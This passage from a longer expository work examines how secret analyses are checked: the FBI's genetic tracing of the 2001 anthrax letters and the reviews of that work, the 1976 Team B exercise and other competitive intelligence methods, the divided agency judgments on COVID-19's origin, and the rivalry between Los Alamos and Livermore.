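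The best-known early suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Fort Detrick laboratory from 1997 to 1999. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months, and by August 2002 the public knew that the FBI was investigating him. He had given presentations about anthrax sent by mail, but biodefense workers often used such scenarios in training. Two days before each mailing, he had also refilled prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax. Investigators later attributed this partly to a persistent sinus and bronchial infection. They excluded him after the genetic tests pointed to a flask in rooms he had never had access to. The Department of Justice describes 18 other people who had seemed suspicious, all of whom it excluded, including a microbiologist whose suicide after the attacks had prompted allegations.

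The flask, labeled RMR-1029, belonged to Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the laboratory. He had assembled its contents in 1997 for vaccine tests. Investigators found that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before both mailings, which was unusual for him, and that he could not explain why. His vaccine program was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. He had a history of serious mental illness and violent threats, and had often driven long distances to mail packages under false names.

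Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins took an overdose. He died on July 29, 2008. The government closed the case on February 19, 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. The Department of Justice released a 92-page summary and about 2,700 pages of FBI documents that day.

### How the FBI matched the letters to a flask

Nearly all the bacteria in the letters were the ordinary Ames strain, but when a technician grew them, a small percentage of the colonies had an unusual texture or color. Geneticists found the mutations behind several of these variants, and outside laboratories spent years developing tests for four of them, called A1, A3, D and E.

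A stock of bacteria with all four variants consists mostly of the ordinary type, with small numbers of each variant mixed in. If the variants are rare among stocks and seldom occur together, two stocks that contain all four probably have a common origin. But a small sample from the true source may happen to contain none of one variant.

In 2002 the FBI began collecting samples from every laboratory known to have the strain. The laboratories sent them to Fort Detrick, which employed some of the possible suspects, and Army scientists there prepared them for the collection. Of the 1,070 samples gathered, 1,059 were usable, and contractors tested them between 2004 and 2007. Only eight tested positive for all four mutations, and laboratory records linked all eight to a flask labeled RMR-1029. The Department of Justice wrote that investigators had "conclusively" identified the flask as the parent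 of the material in the letters.

### From a flask to a person

A match of this kind can identify where material came from more easily than who used it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people had access to the Ames strain and that investigators initially give each a 0.1 percent probability of being the culprit. Fifty of them could have taken material from the flask. The match then makes investigators 95 percent sure that the letter material came from the flask.

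Each of the fifty now has a probability of guilt of 0.95 ÷ 50 = 1.9 percent. That is 19 times as high as before, but any one of them is still almost certainly innocent. The probability for each of the other 950 falls to 0.05 ÷ 950, or about 0.005 percent. If investigators should have been only 50 percent sure of the match, the probability for each of the fifty drops to 1 percent, and for each of the others it rises tenfold, to about 0.05 percent. An overstated match would therefore have affected the case for excluding someone like Hatfill even more than the case against someone like Ivins.

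Other evidence has to single out one of the fifty. If the culprit was 20 times as likely as an innocent colleague to have worked alone on the nights in question, the probability of guilt for someone who did so rises from 1.9 percent to about 28 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 89 percent. The FBI had several such pieces of evidence on Ivins, so its case could be strong even if the genetics were not conclusive. But investigators who search one person's life for years are likely to find some odd behavior, as they did with Hatfill, and it is hard to estimate how much more likely a guilty person was to show it than an innocent one.

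### What the Academies could and could not review

The FBI asked the Academies' committee whether the bureau's scientific techniques were reliable and whether it had drawn appropriate conclusions from them. The committee's instructions ruled out any opinion on anyone's guilt or on how much the scientific evidence proved in any part of the case. The committee also did not examine the fingerprints, fibers, handwriting or behavioral analysis. Its members were volunteers, and other experts reviewed their report before publication, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*.

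The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes how hard it was to establish what the FBI had concluded. The FBI gave the committee about 9,000 pages but no written set of scientific conclusions, and its officials' statements in briefings differed from the Department of Justice's public statements. At the end of the study, the FBI supplied another 641 pages.

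The committee also learned only then about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Tests had found DNA from the Ames strain in some of them, but the results were inconsistent, and nobody had grown live anthrax from the samples. Such traces might mean little, since a sensitive test can pick up contamination. The Department of Justice said that agents had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters, but the committee did not have enough information to judge the overseas results.

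In November 2010 officials told the committee that other relevant information was classified. A group of agency directors and leading scientists with top-secret clearances had advised the FBI for years and worked with classified material. The committee decided not to look at the classified material, because it had agreed with the FBI that everything it considered would become public and it did not want to delay its report. Readers could therefore check the committee's work, but it had less evidence than the FBI's own advisers. It recommended a review of the classified records, including all the overseas data.

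The report, published in February 2011, concluded that the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It found the genetic results "consistent with" an origin in RMR-1029, but not proof of it. Two stocks might have acquired some of the same mutations independently, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

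Two other findings weakened particular arguments against Ivins. The Department of Justice had said that the mailer must have had significant technical skill, which would have excluded many people with access to the flask. The committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work required. The second finding concerned a sample that Ivins had submitted in 2002, supposedly from RMR-1029. Tests found none of the four mutations in it. The department argued that a properly prepared sample of RMR-1029 must have contained at least one of them, and treated the submission as a sign of guilt. The committee concluded that the genetic evidence for a different source was weaker than the department had claimed.

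GAO later found an example that supports the committee's caution. Of two samples from one stock, one was positive on every test and the other negative on every test. The scientist who supplied them told GAO that he had not followed the FBI's instructions when he selected the negative one, although an FBI investigator was present. A scientist who failed to follow the instructions could therefore submit a sample that tested negative without intending to deceive, but this does not show what happened in Ivins's case.

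The National Research Council committee was closer to the FBI's view on whether someone had treated the powder to make it more dangerous. An early laboratory finding had suggested that someone had, and an Army scientist said so publicly in 2001. Other scientists later examined the material with a more sensitive instrument and disagreed, and in 2008 the Army scientist called the earlier statement "an honest mistake". The committee also found no evidence of deliberate treatment, but noted that two kinds of measurement on one of the letters did not agree and that nobody had given it a compelling explanation for the difference.

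The FBI replied on the day the report came out. In the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, officials praised the committee and agreed that science alone rarely solves a case. They said the FBI had "long maintained" that the whole investigation, including evidence the committee had not examined, identified Ivins. That is a reasonable account of how detectives work, but officials neither defended nor withdrew the department's claim, made a year earlier, that the genetic finding was conclusive.

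### What the auditors found in the tests

Three members of Congress then asked GAO to look more closely at the genetic tests and the statistics. The American Statistical Association's forensic science committee reviewed GAO's planned method and a draft of its report, according to Amstat News' *GAO to FBI*.

GAO found that the tests generally worked and met the FBI's requirements. But the FBI had let four contractors develop them in different ways. One had skipped a standard round of checks, and none had calculated how much statistical confidence to place in the results.

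In the FBI's original trials, the tests missed no mutation present at a detectable level. In August and September 2007, with about three-quarters of the FBI's collection already screened, the contractors tried the tests under more realistic conditions, on 30 samples from the flask RMR-1029. The table shows how often the tests found each mutation in those samples and in the FBI's collection. GAO used shipping records to separate laboratories with a direct link to the one that held the flask from those with no link at all.

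| Mutation | Found in samples from the flask | Found in samples from directly linked laboratories | Found in samples from unlinked laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 17 of 30 | 32 of 739 (4.3%) | 0 of 119 |
| A3 | 29 of 30 | 20 of 739 (2.7%) | 0 of 119 |
| D | 24 of 30 | 49 of 739 (6.6%) | 8 of 119 (6.7%) |
| E | 30 of 30 | 22 of 739 (3.0%) | 0 of 119 |

If the misses were independent, a sample from the flask would test positive for all four mutations with probability 17/30 × 29/30 × 24/30 × 30/30, or about 44 percent. More than half of such samples would appear not to match. The FBI counted eight matches, but it could therefore have missed other stocks with the same four mutations.

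GAO used the error rates to estimate, for each sample, the probability that the original stock had contained all four mutations, given the test results. Besides the eight known matches, 16 samples had a probability above 1 percent. Fifteen came from the same two laboratories that had supplied the matches. The other came from a laboratory with no link to the flask, and its probability ranged from 0 to 19 percent depending on how GAO treated two inconclusive results. Three other samples of the same material were negative on every test. It is therefore unlikely that the letters' source was a different laboratory whose match the tests had missed, although GAO's calculation assumed that the mutations were at least as common in other stocks as in RMR-1029 or the letters.

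The table's last column also partly answers the committee's question about mutations arising independently. D was as common in unlinked laboratories as in linked ones, so its presence is weak evidence of where a sample came from. The other three did not appear in any unlinked sample, which favors the FBI's interpretation. But with only 119 samples, the true rate for each could be as high as about 2.5 percent, close to the rates of A3 and E in linked laboratories. Samples from the same laboratory may also be related, which would make the evidence weaker than 119 independent samples would provide.

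The collection was incomplete and partly duplicated. The FBI's written instructions were unclear about which stocks to submit, and one laboratory sent three samples before a search there found another 68. Searches of three laboratories supplied 29 percent of the usable samples. They also produced 14 duplicates of stocks already in the collection, and only three of these gave the same results as the originals on every test.

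GAO recommended that the FBI set common standards for validating such tests and involve statisticians from the start of an investigation. In a letter reprinted in GAO (2014), the FBI accepted both recommendations and said it had already made significant progress. But it objected to the term "false negative", because it believed a negative result from RMR-1029 usually meant that the small sample had contained too little of the mutation, not that the test had failed. GAO replied that it was judging the whole process, from sampling to analysis. The distinction matters for improving the tests, but either way the FBI could mistake a matching stock for one that didn't match.

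### Secrecy, a new science and avoidable mistakes

Secrecy explains some of these problems. The committee could not see the classified records, and law-enforcement rules kept the FBI's scientific files from everyone else until the committee published its report. The Department of Justice also left grand jury material, sealed court orders and an off-the-record interview with Ivins out of its public summary.

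Other problems arose because the field was new. In 2001 nobody had published standards for validating this kind of test, and the first guidelines appeared two years later. Scientists did not know how often anthrax acquires particular mutations in a laboratory. Fast, cheap whole-genome sequencing, which would have allowed a much fuller comparison than four mutations did, became practical only late in the investigation. An outside reviewer with full access to the files would still have lacked this knowledge.

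The FBI could have avoided some mistakes even then. In 2007 it asked a "red team" of scientists to review its methods. The team found the basic methods sound but recommended experiments to learn how growing conditions affect the four mutations. Those experiments might have shown whether the same combination of mutations could arise in an unrelated stock. The FBI told the Academies' committee that it considered such studies academic and had not done them. The FBI also commissioned a statistical analysis in 2008, after it settled on Ivins. The analysis treated related samples as independent, and the FBI did not use the results.

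More openness might have led someone else to do the missing experiments. If the FBI had published the four mutations while it was collecting samples, other anthrax researchers could have studied them. But the culprit was probably an anthrax researcher too, and could have used the information to tamper with samples or choose which ones to submit. That was a good reason for secrecy in 2002, but a much weaker one after the FBI had collected the samples and its only remaining suspect had died. Even so, the scientific files were not made public until 2011.

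### The missing trial

A trial would have tested the whole case. The Academies' committee and GAO examined only the science, and both declined to judge the FBI's conclusion about Ivins. Yet most of the evidence that distinguished Ivins from other people with access to the flask was not scientific. Defense lawyers could have questioned his colleagues about his working hours, asked how the FBI had ruled out everyone else, and called witnesses. Instead, the public has the prosecution's summary without a reply from the defense.

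A federal judge would also have considered whether the scientific evidence was reliable enough to present to a jury. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges consider whether a technique has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. The error rate would have been difficult for prosecutors, because the FBI's summary reported eight matches without a measure of uncertainty. The defense could have used the 2007 results to argue that the tests often missed mutations in the flask's own material, and prosecutors could have replied that missed mutations do not create false matches.

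A trial might not have settled the matter, however. Ivins could have pleaded guilty, or the judge could have limited the genetic evidence and left the jury to decide on the rest. Jurors would have had no special expertise in microbial genetics, and an acquittal would have meant only that prosecutors had not proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. But prosecutors would have had to defend the word "conclusively" against hostile experts, and a judge could have ordered them to hand over relevant files, a power that neither the Academies nor GAO had over the FBI.

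### What microbial forensics adopted

The FBI had no laboratory program for microbial forensics in 2001. In 2004 the government set up a national center for the work, now part of the DHS laboratory at Fort Detrick. Before the center uses a test in a case, its staff check the developers' data and repeat the validation. The center works under an international standard for laboratory quality, and an outside body inspects it periodically. According to GAO, the center designed these procedures partly to meet the courts' requirements for scientific evidence. The FBI also formed an internal statistics group and began consulting the American Statistical Association.

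The FBI did not conduct its own study of the lessons of the case. One official told GAO that the attacks were unique, the case was closed, and the Academies' report had served that purpose.

By 2014 the FBI planned to sequence whole genomes in future investigations instead of testing for a few chosen mutations. Sequencing shows many more differences between two samples, but investigators still need to know how often those differences arise by chance. DHS was funding research on that question, but GAO could not say when the research would produce an answer. The National Research Council thought the newer methods might strengthen or weaken the link between the letters and RMR-1029, and urged the government to preserve all the remaining samples.

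## Team B and other rival analyses of the same secrets

At a trial, defense lawyers with access to the evidence could have challenged the FBI's case against Ivins. In 1976 the CIA gave outside critics a similar role by letting them see the secrets behind its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and write their own estimates. Intelligence officials call this competitive analysis, in which two or more separate teams get the same question and usually the same secrets. The 1976 exercise, known as Team B, did not concern biology, but it is the best-documented test of competitive analysis, and Soviet records later showed who was right on several points.

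### Why critics challenged the estimates

American agencies had already misjudged Soviet missile forces in both directions. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that in December 1957 the agencies predicted the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had four. In 1964 they guessed too low, expecting 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, when there were 1,371. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had already decided to build more than 1,000.

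By the mid-1970s a treaty limited the number of launchers, and the argument turned to Soviet aims. Arms control might work if Soviet leaders wanted only to match the United States, but it probably would not if they wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the intelligence estimates were too complacent. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorize a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the next year.

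The agencies' own review process had also changed in 1973, when Colby abolished the board that criticized draft estimates collectively and gave the work to individual officers without staffs. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* places Team B in the longer history of how the agencies produced estimates from the Johnson presidency to Carter's.

### The rules and the members

The advisory board's new chairman proposed the ground rules to Bush (Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*). Three outside panels would study the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defenses against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives. Each panel would see everything the government knew about its subject and write a draft without consulting the agencies' analysts, who became "Team A". The teams would then exchange drafts, defend their arguments face to face, revise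 their drafts and comment on each other's. They would not seek a compromise, and senior officials would receive both versions.

These rules avoided a common weakness of joint estimates, which is that agencies bargain over a single text and move dissent into footnotes. The choice of members was less careful. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, which became famous as Team B. The panel's report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that officials had "deliberately selected" the members from analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had twelve weeks and admitted that this was too little.

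Accounts differ on who picked Team B's members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the advisory board took an active part. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insisted that he chose every member himself, with Bush's approval. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a memorandum of the panel's first meeting, records that he hoped to recruit the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze, which supports his account in that one case. Pipes also told the meeting that the board had set no fixed mandate. The panel then spent much of its effort criticizing estimates as far back as 1962 instead of writing an alternative to the current one.

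### What Team B argued

Team B mainly accused analysts of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons only to deter one. Team B argued that Soviet leaders sought superiority and believed they could fight and win. It also said that analysts relied too heavily on data from satellites and other technical sources, neglected Soviet military writing, and examined each weapon separately, which hid the scale of the whole buildup.

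Mirror-imaging is a danger, and mistaken assumptions about Soviet aims contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argues that some of the same faults persist in American assessments of adversaries.

Team B sometimes drew conclusions that no evidence could have refuted. The agencies saw little chance that the Soviet navy would learn to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on detection methods that did not rely on sound, and called the absence of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The CIA later reasoned similarly about Iraq, taking years of fruitless inspections as a sign that the weapons were well hidden.

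### How both sides scored

| Question | The agencies | Team B | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers in mid-1970 | 400 to 700, in a 1964 forecast | Criticized the 1960s estimates as too low | 1,371 |
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads | Half would land within about 470 meters | More accurate than that | Half landed within 650 to 700 meters |
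| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets near the Soviet Union | Perhaps 500 by early 1984, and usable against the United States | 235 by 1984 |
| New ways of finding submarines | Little chance of success within ten years | Possibly already in use | The threat did not appear |
| Economic limits on the buildup | Possible | Unlikely in the foreseeable future | Leaders had just slowed military spending and did not speed it up for nine years |
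| Whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war | The agencies disagreed | Apparently yes | Former officials said no |

Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who also worked on arms control negotiations, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. He had reason to favor that side of the argument, but Soviet documents support him on missile accuracy. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) used a Soviet official's papers to show that the agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy. After Team B's challenge, the agencies lowered their estimate of the missiles' error from 470 meters to about 400, which was even less accurate. Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence rather than Team B, so the panel may not have caused this one.

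Small errors in estimates of missile accuracy had large consequences, because the agencies used these estimates to judge whether a surprise attack could destroy American missiles in their silos. Suppose, for illustration, that a warhead must land within 300 meters of a silo to destroy it. If half of all warheads land within *r* meters of the target, the chance that one lands close enough is 1 − 0.5^((300/*r*)²). With *r* = 250, about what the agencies assumed for the next generation of missiles, the chance is 63 percent. With *r* = 400, close to the result of Soviet flight tests, it is 32 percent. Podvig found that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American agencies had credited it with ten years earlier.

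Team B was partly right about Soviet aims. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1995 study for which a Pentagon contractor interviewed senior Soviet officers and weapons specialists. They said the Soviet Union had sought to have more missiles than the United States, as Team B believed, but because it feared an American first strike. They also said the high command knew a nuclear war would be catastrophic. Retired officers have reasons to describe their intentions as defensive, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the flight tests.

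Both teams treated the buildup mainly as evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, and the interviews also suggest that they missed another cause. According to the contractor's study, weapons manufacturers had much of the power and delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, partly to protect jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded. If the study is correct, though, even a fair contest between the two teams would have left out an important explanation.

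### Whether the members' views spoiled the exercise

The Senate committee accepted that outsiders should review estimates and found some of Team B's criticisms valid, but it concluded that the panel's membership had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for political pressure on the agencies. The agencies had also weakened their own side by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prominent opponents.

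Senator Moynihan, who later led the commission on government secrecy, defended the selection. He argued that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. By the same reasoning, a similar panel in 1962 should have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead of the late 1950s.

Moynihan was right that a rival team is useless if it agrees with the first. But a team that looks only for underestimates will find few overestimates, and by 1976 the agencies were making both kinds of error. Garthoff thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C". A panel told to look for overestimates could have challenged the agencies' estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, which were already too high.

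The committee thought the technical panels had been the most useful part of the exercise because the two sides had argued constructively there. The committee deliberately did not judge whose estimates were correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. Later evidence on missile accuracy supports his objection, since one of the panels the committee praised had argued in the wrong direction.

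Secrecy made a fair public hearing of Team B's conclusions impossible. Someone leaked them to the press in December 1976, which gave the public a political argument without the evidence needed to settle it. Pipes complained that prominent scientists dismissed the report without having seen it, but they could not have read it because it was Top Secret.

### Four ways to challenge an assessment

Rival analysts, devil's advocates and red cells do different jobs, though Team B is often called a red team. A devil's advocate argues against a conclusion whether or not they believe it is wrong. A red cell is a small group that writes deliberately speculative papers. Structured methods require analysts to set out their reasoning in steps.

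| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival team | The same question and evidence, given to different people | A second complete assessment | A weak inference, or an explanation the first team ignored |
| Devil's advocate | A draft conclusion and an order to oppose it | The best case against the draft | An assumption nobody has defended |
| Red cell | A broad problem and permission to speculate | Unlikely scenarios or an adversary's point of view | A possibility nobody has considered |
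| Structured method | A list of explanations and the evidence for and against each | A record of how the evidence bears on each one | Evidence that seems to support one explanation but fits them all |

CIA director George Tenet set up the agency's Red Cell just after the September 11 attacks. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, its analysts asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such a paper can be useful even if the scenario never happens, but readers cannot learn from it how likely the scenario is.

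After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. Israel was surprised again in October 2023, which shows that such a unit does not guarantee that leaders will act on a dissenting view. Readers may discount dissent from someone whose job is to disagree. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that had only a devil's advocate.

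None of the four methods reliably exposes a fabricated source. Two teams given Curveball's reports without the warnings about him could have argued for months about what Iraq's trucks were for without learning that he had made up his account.

### The law and standards after Iraq

After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure in Iraq, Congress required the agencies to look routinely for alternatives to their conclusions. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate. The law also required one official to check the quality of finished assessments and another to hear analysts' complaints of bias or political pressure.

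The director's office turned these duties into analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain when a judgment has changed. The standards also assign numerical ranges to probability words, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely". Confidence is separate and reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so an analyst can think an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

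The 2002 Iraq estimate would have failed several of these requirements, since its authors did not tell readers how little they knew about Curveball. But the standards work only if reviewers apply them consistently. *Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) had 15 people use criteria based on the standards to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual graders often disagreed, even after training. Combining their grades gave much more consistent results, though consistent grades don't show that a report's judgments are accurate. The paper recommended at least three graders for each report.

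### Experiments on competing hypotheses

The best-known structured method is analysis of competing hypotheses. The CIA officer Richards Heuer devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation do not help the analyst choose among them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

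The method could have helped with Iraq, where analysts counted satellite images of buildings as support for Curveball's story. If they had used a grid, they might have remembered that the buildings would have been there whether or not Iraq had mobile laboratories.

However, the simplest form of the method can also mislead, because it counts the items of evidence against each explanation without weighing them. Suppose two items count slightly against explanation A, each multiplying its odds against explanation B by 0.8, and a third counts heavily against B, multiplying B's odds against A by 0.1. Counting favors B, which has one item against it while A has two. But if the explanations were equally plausible at the start and the items are independent, multiplying the odds favors A by 6.4 to 1 (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1).

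Experiments have given the method little support:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lehner and colleagues (2008), *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* | 24 people, some of them professional analysts | The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience |
| Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* | 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in the method | The trained group judged the usefulness of information better but was slightly less accurate |
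| Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* | 50 intelligence analysts | The evidence on bias was mixed, and the method may have increased inconsistency and error |

The two later papers have overlapping authors and similar designs, so together they are weaker evidence than two unrelated studies would be. Dhami and colleagues found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps, so a more disciplined group might do better. A short exercise with supplied evidence also differs from months of work on a secret program. The agencies had taught the method for years without good evidence that it made judgments more accurate, though the experiments do not show that it is useless.

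Simple arithmetic did better in the 2018 experiment. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ between analysts but not a mistake they share. An agency can use this method only if its analysts state their probabilities as numbers.

### Separate judgments on the origin of COVID-19

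The origin of COVID-19 is the most prominent biological question on which American agencies have published a disagreement. In May 2021 President Biden gave them 90 days to assess whether the virus first infected a person through contact with an animal or through an accident connected with laboratory research in Wuhan, China. ODNI, which coordinates the agencies, set out their separate positions instead of forcing a joint conclusion, both in the public summary that August and in a further report in June 2023. The CIA announced in January 2025 that it had changed its position.

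| Body | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural exposure, low confidence | Natural exposure | No change announced |
| FBI | Laboratory incident, moderate confidence | Laboratory incident | No change announced |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory incident, reportedly with low confidence | No change announced |
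| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Research-related origin more likely, low confidence |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No change announced |

The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all thought nobody had genetically engineered it. The FBI and the Energy Department favored a laboratory incident as the explanation, but for different reasons.

The CIA announced its new position days after John Ratcliffe, who had long favored the laboratory explanation, became its director. The timing raised suspicion, but the review had begun under his predecessor. According to news reports, the CIA had reconsidered existing evidence and had no important new intelligence. It still called both explanations plausible.

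Counting how many agencies take each side exaggerates the importance of such a change. An agency that moves from 49 to 51 percent confidence switches sides, although its view has hardly changed, while one that moves from 55 to 80 percent stays where it was. The agencies did not publish their probabilities, so readers can't tell how far the CIA's view moved. The agencies' positions also aren't independent, because all the agencies were working from much of the same incomplete evidence.

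Publishing the split made the estimate more honest, because readers could see at once that the evidence was weak, as readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate could not. But nobody has established the truth, so it is hard to show that the disagreement made any agency's judgment more accurate. China has withheld early patient records and other data that might settle the question, much as the Soviet Union controlled the evidence from Sverdlovsk.

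The public also learned much more about what the agencies concluded than about why. Outside virologists could not examine the Energy Department's reasoning, for example. By contrast, when Worobey and colleagues (2022) mapped the homes of 155 early patients and found that they clustered around a Wuhan market, critics could object that doctors might have looked for cases mainly near the market. That exchange did not settle the question either, but other scientists learned from it which data to look for.

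Some disagreement also stayed hidden. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that three scientists at a military medical intelligence center had concluded that the COVID-19 virus was manipulated in a laboratory, but that their analysis did not reach the president's 2021 review. They may have been wrong, but a process meant to show disagreement should have included their case and the objections to it. German newspapers reported in 2025 that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent in a 2020 assessment that the government kept secret.

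Debate has since turned to how the American review was conducted. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, who had become director of national intelligence in 2025, accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease official, of steering the agencies away from the laboratory explanation (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*). Even if true, the allegation would not show where the virus came from. In November a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's position that it could not release more records. The officer said that reports on the origins remained readable after sensitive passages were removed (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). Kamb's article appeared on the website of U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure.

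### When officials reopen old judgments

A new administration may have good reason to review its predecessor's intelligence assessments, since analysts seldom volunteer their own mistakes, but it may also want a particular answer. Two disputes in 2025 concerned the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election and that Vladimir Putin had hoped to help Donald Trump win.

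Ratcliffe ordered the first review, and the CIA published it in July 2025. The reviewers found that the agencies had worked in a hurry, that their leaders had been unusually involved, and that the evidence about Putin's hopes did not justify the CIA's "high confidence". The National Security Agency had expressed only moderate confidence in that judgment at the time. The reviewers did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered. Ratcliffe went further than the review and accused former officials of manipulating the intelligence.

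Later that month Gabbard released other documents and alleged a "treasonous conspiracy" by Obama administration officials. Some of the documents stated that Russia had not changed vote counts through cyberattacks. The 2017 assessment had not claimed that it did; it concerned hacked e-mails and propaganda. Gabbard also released a report by Republican staff of the House intelligence committee that disputed the judgment about Putin's hopes. A bipartisan inquiry by the Senate intelligence committee had found the assessment sound in 2020. Readers could compare the two committees' arguments, although both relied partly on secret evidence.

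A dispute over a current assessment shows the pressure more directly. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut the administration's legal case for some deportations. The New York Times reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked analysts to rework the assessment so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and deputy, and her office said she did so to end the politicization of intelligence.

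In August Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing or mishandling intelligence. Several had worked on Russia or on the 2017 assessment. Without a clearance, a former analyst can't see the classified evidence in a new review or serve on a rival team that needs it.

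## Two nuclear weapons laboratories checking each other

Team B lasted only a few months, but the United States has kept two rival nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. Both design nuclear explosives, and scientists at each have the clearances and knowledge to find mistakes in the other's work.

### Competition among people who could not publish

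Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller, who later served on the board that asked for Team B, argued that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and demanded a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission resisted until the Air Force supported the idea. A second group of designers would also reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015).

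According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history, its scientists at first mainly built instruments for hydrogen bomb tests. They soon began designing weapons that were deliberately different from those of Los Alamos. The first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 their designs had begun to succeed.

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These partly served as peer review, because each team had to defend its choices against rivals who understood them. Weapons scientists also have classified, peer-reviewed journals, according to *Lawsuit alleges scientific misconduct at U.S. nuclear weapons lab* (2020), but only people with clearances can read them.

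Test explosions were the final check on a weapon design. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992, and some designs did not perform as expected. The laboratories then shared the results to find out why. Because they could test, they reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson went to Livermore in 1987 to do fieldwork, as he recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* He came to see nuclear tests as rites of passage that bound the scientists together. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that mastering a test strengthened their shared belief that competent people could control nuclear weapons. Secrecy kept them from discussing their work with outsiders, including their families. One wife learned about her husband's project only when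 she sat in on Gusterson's interview with him.

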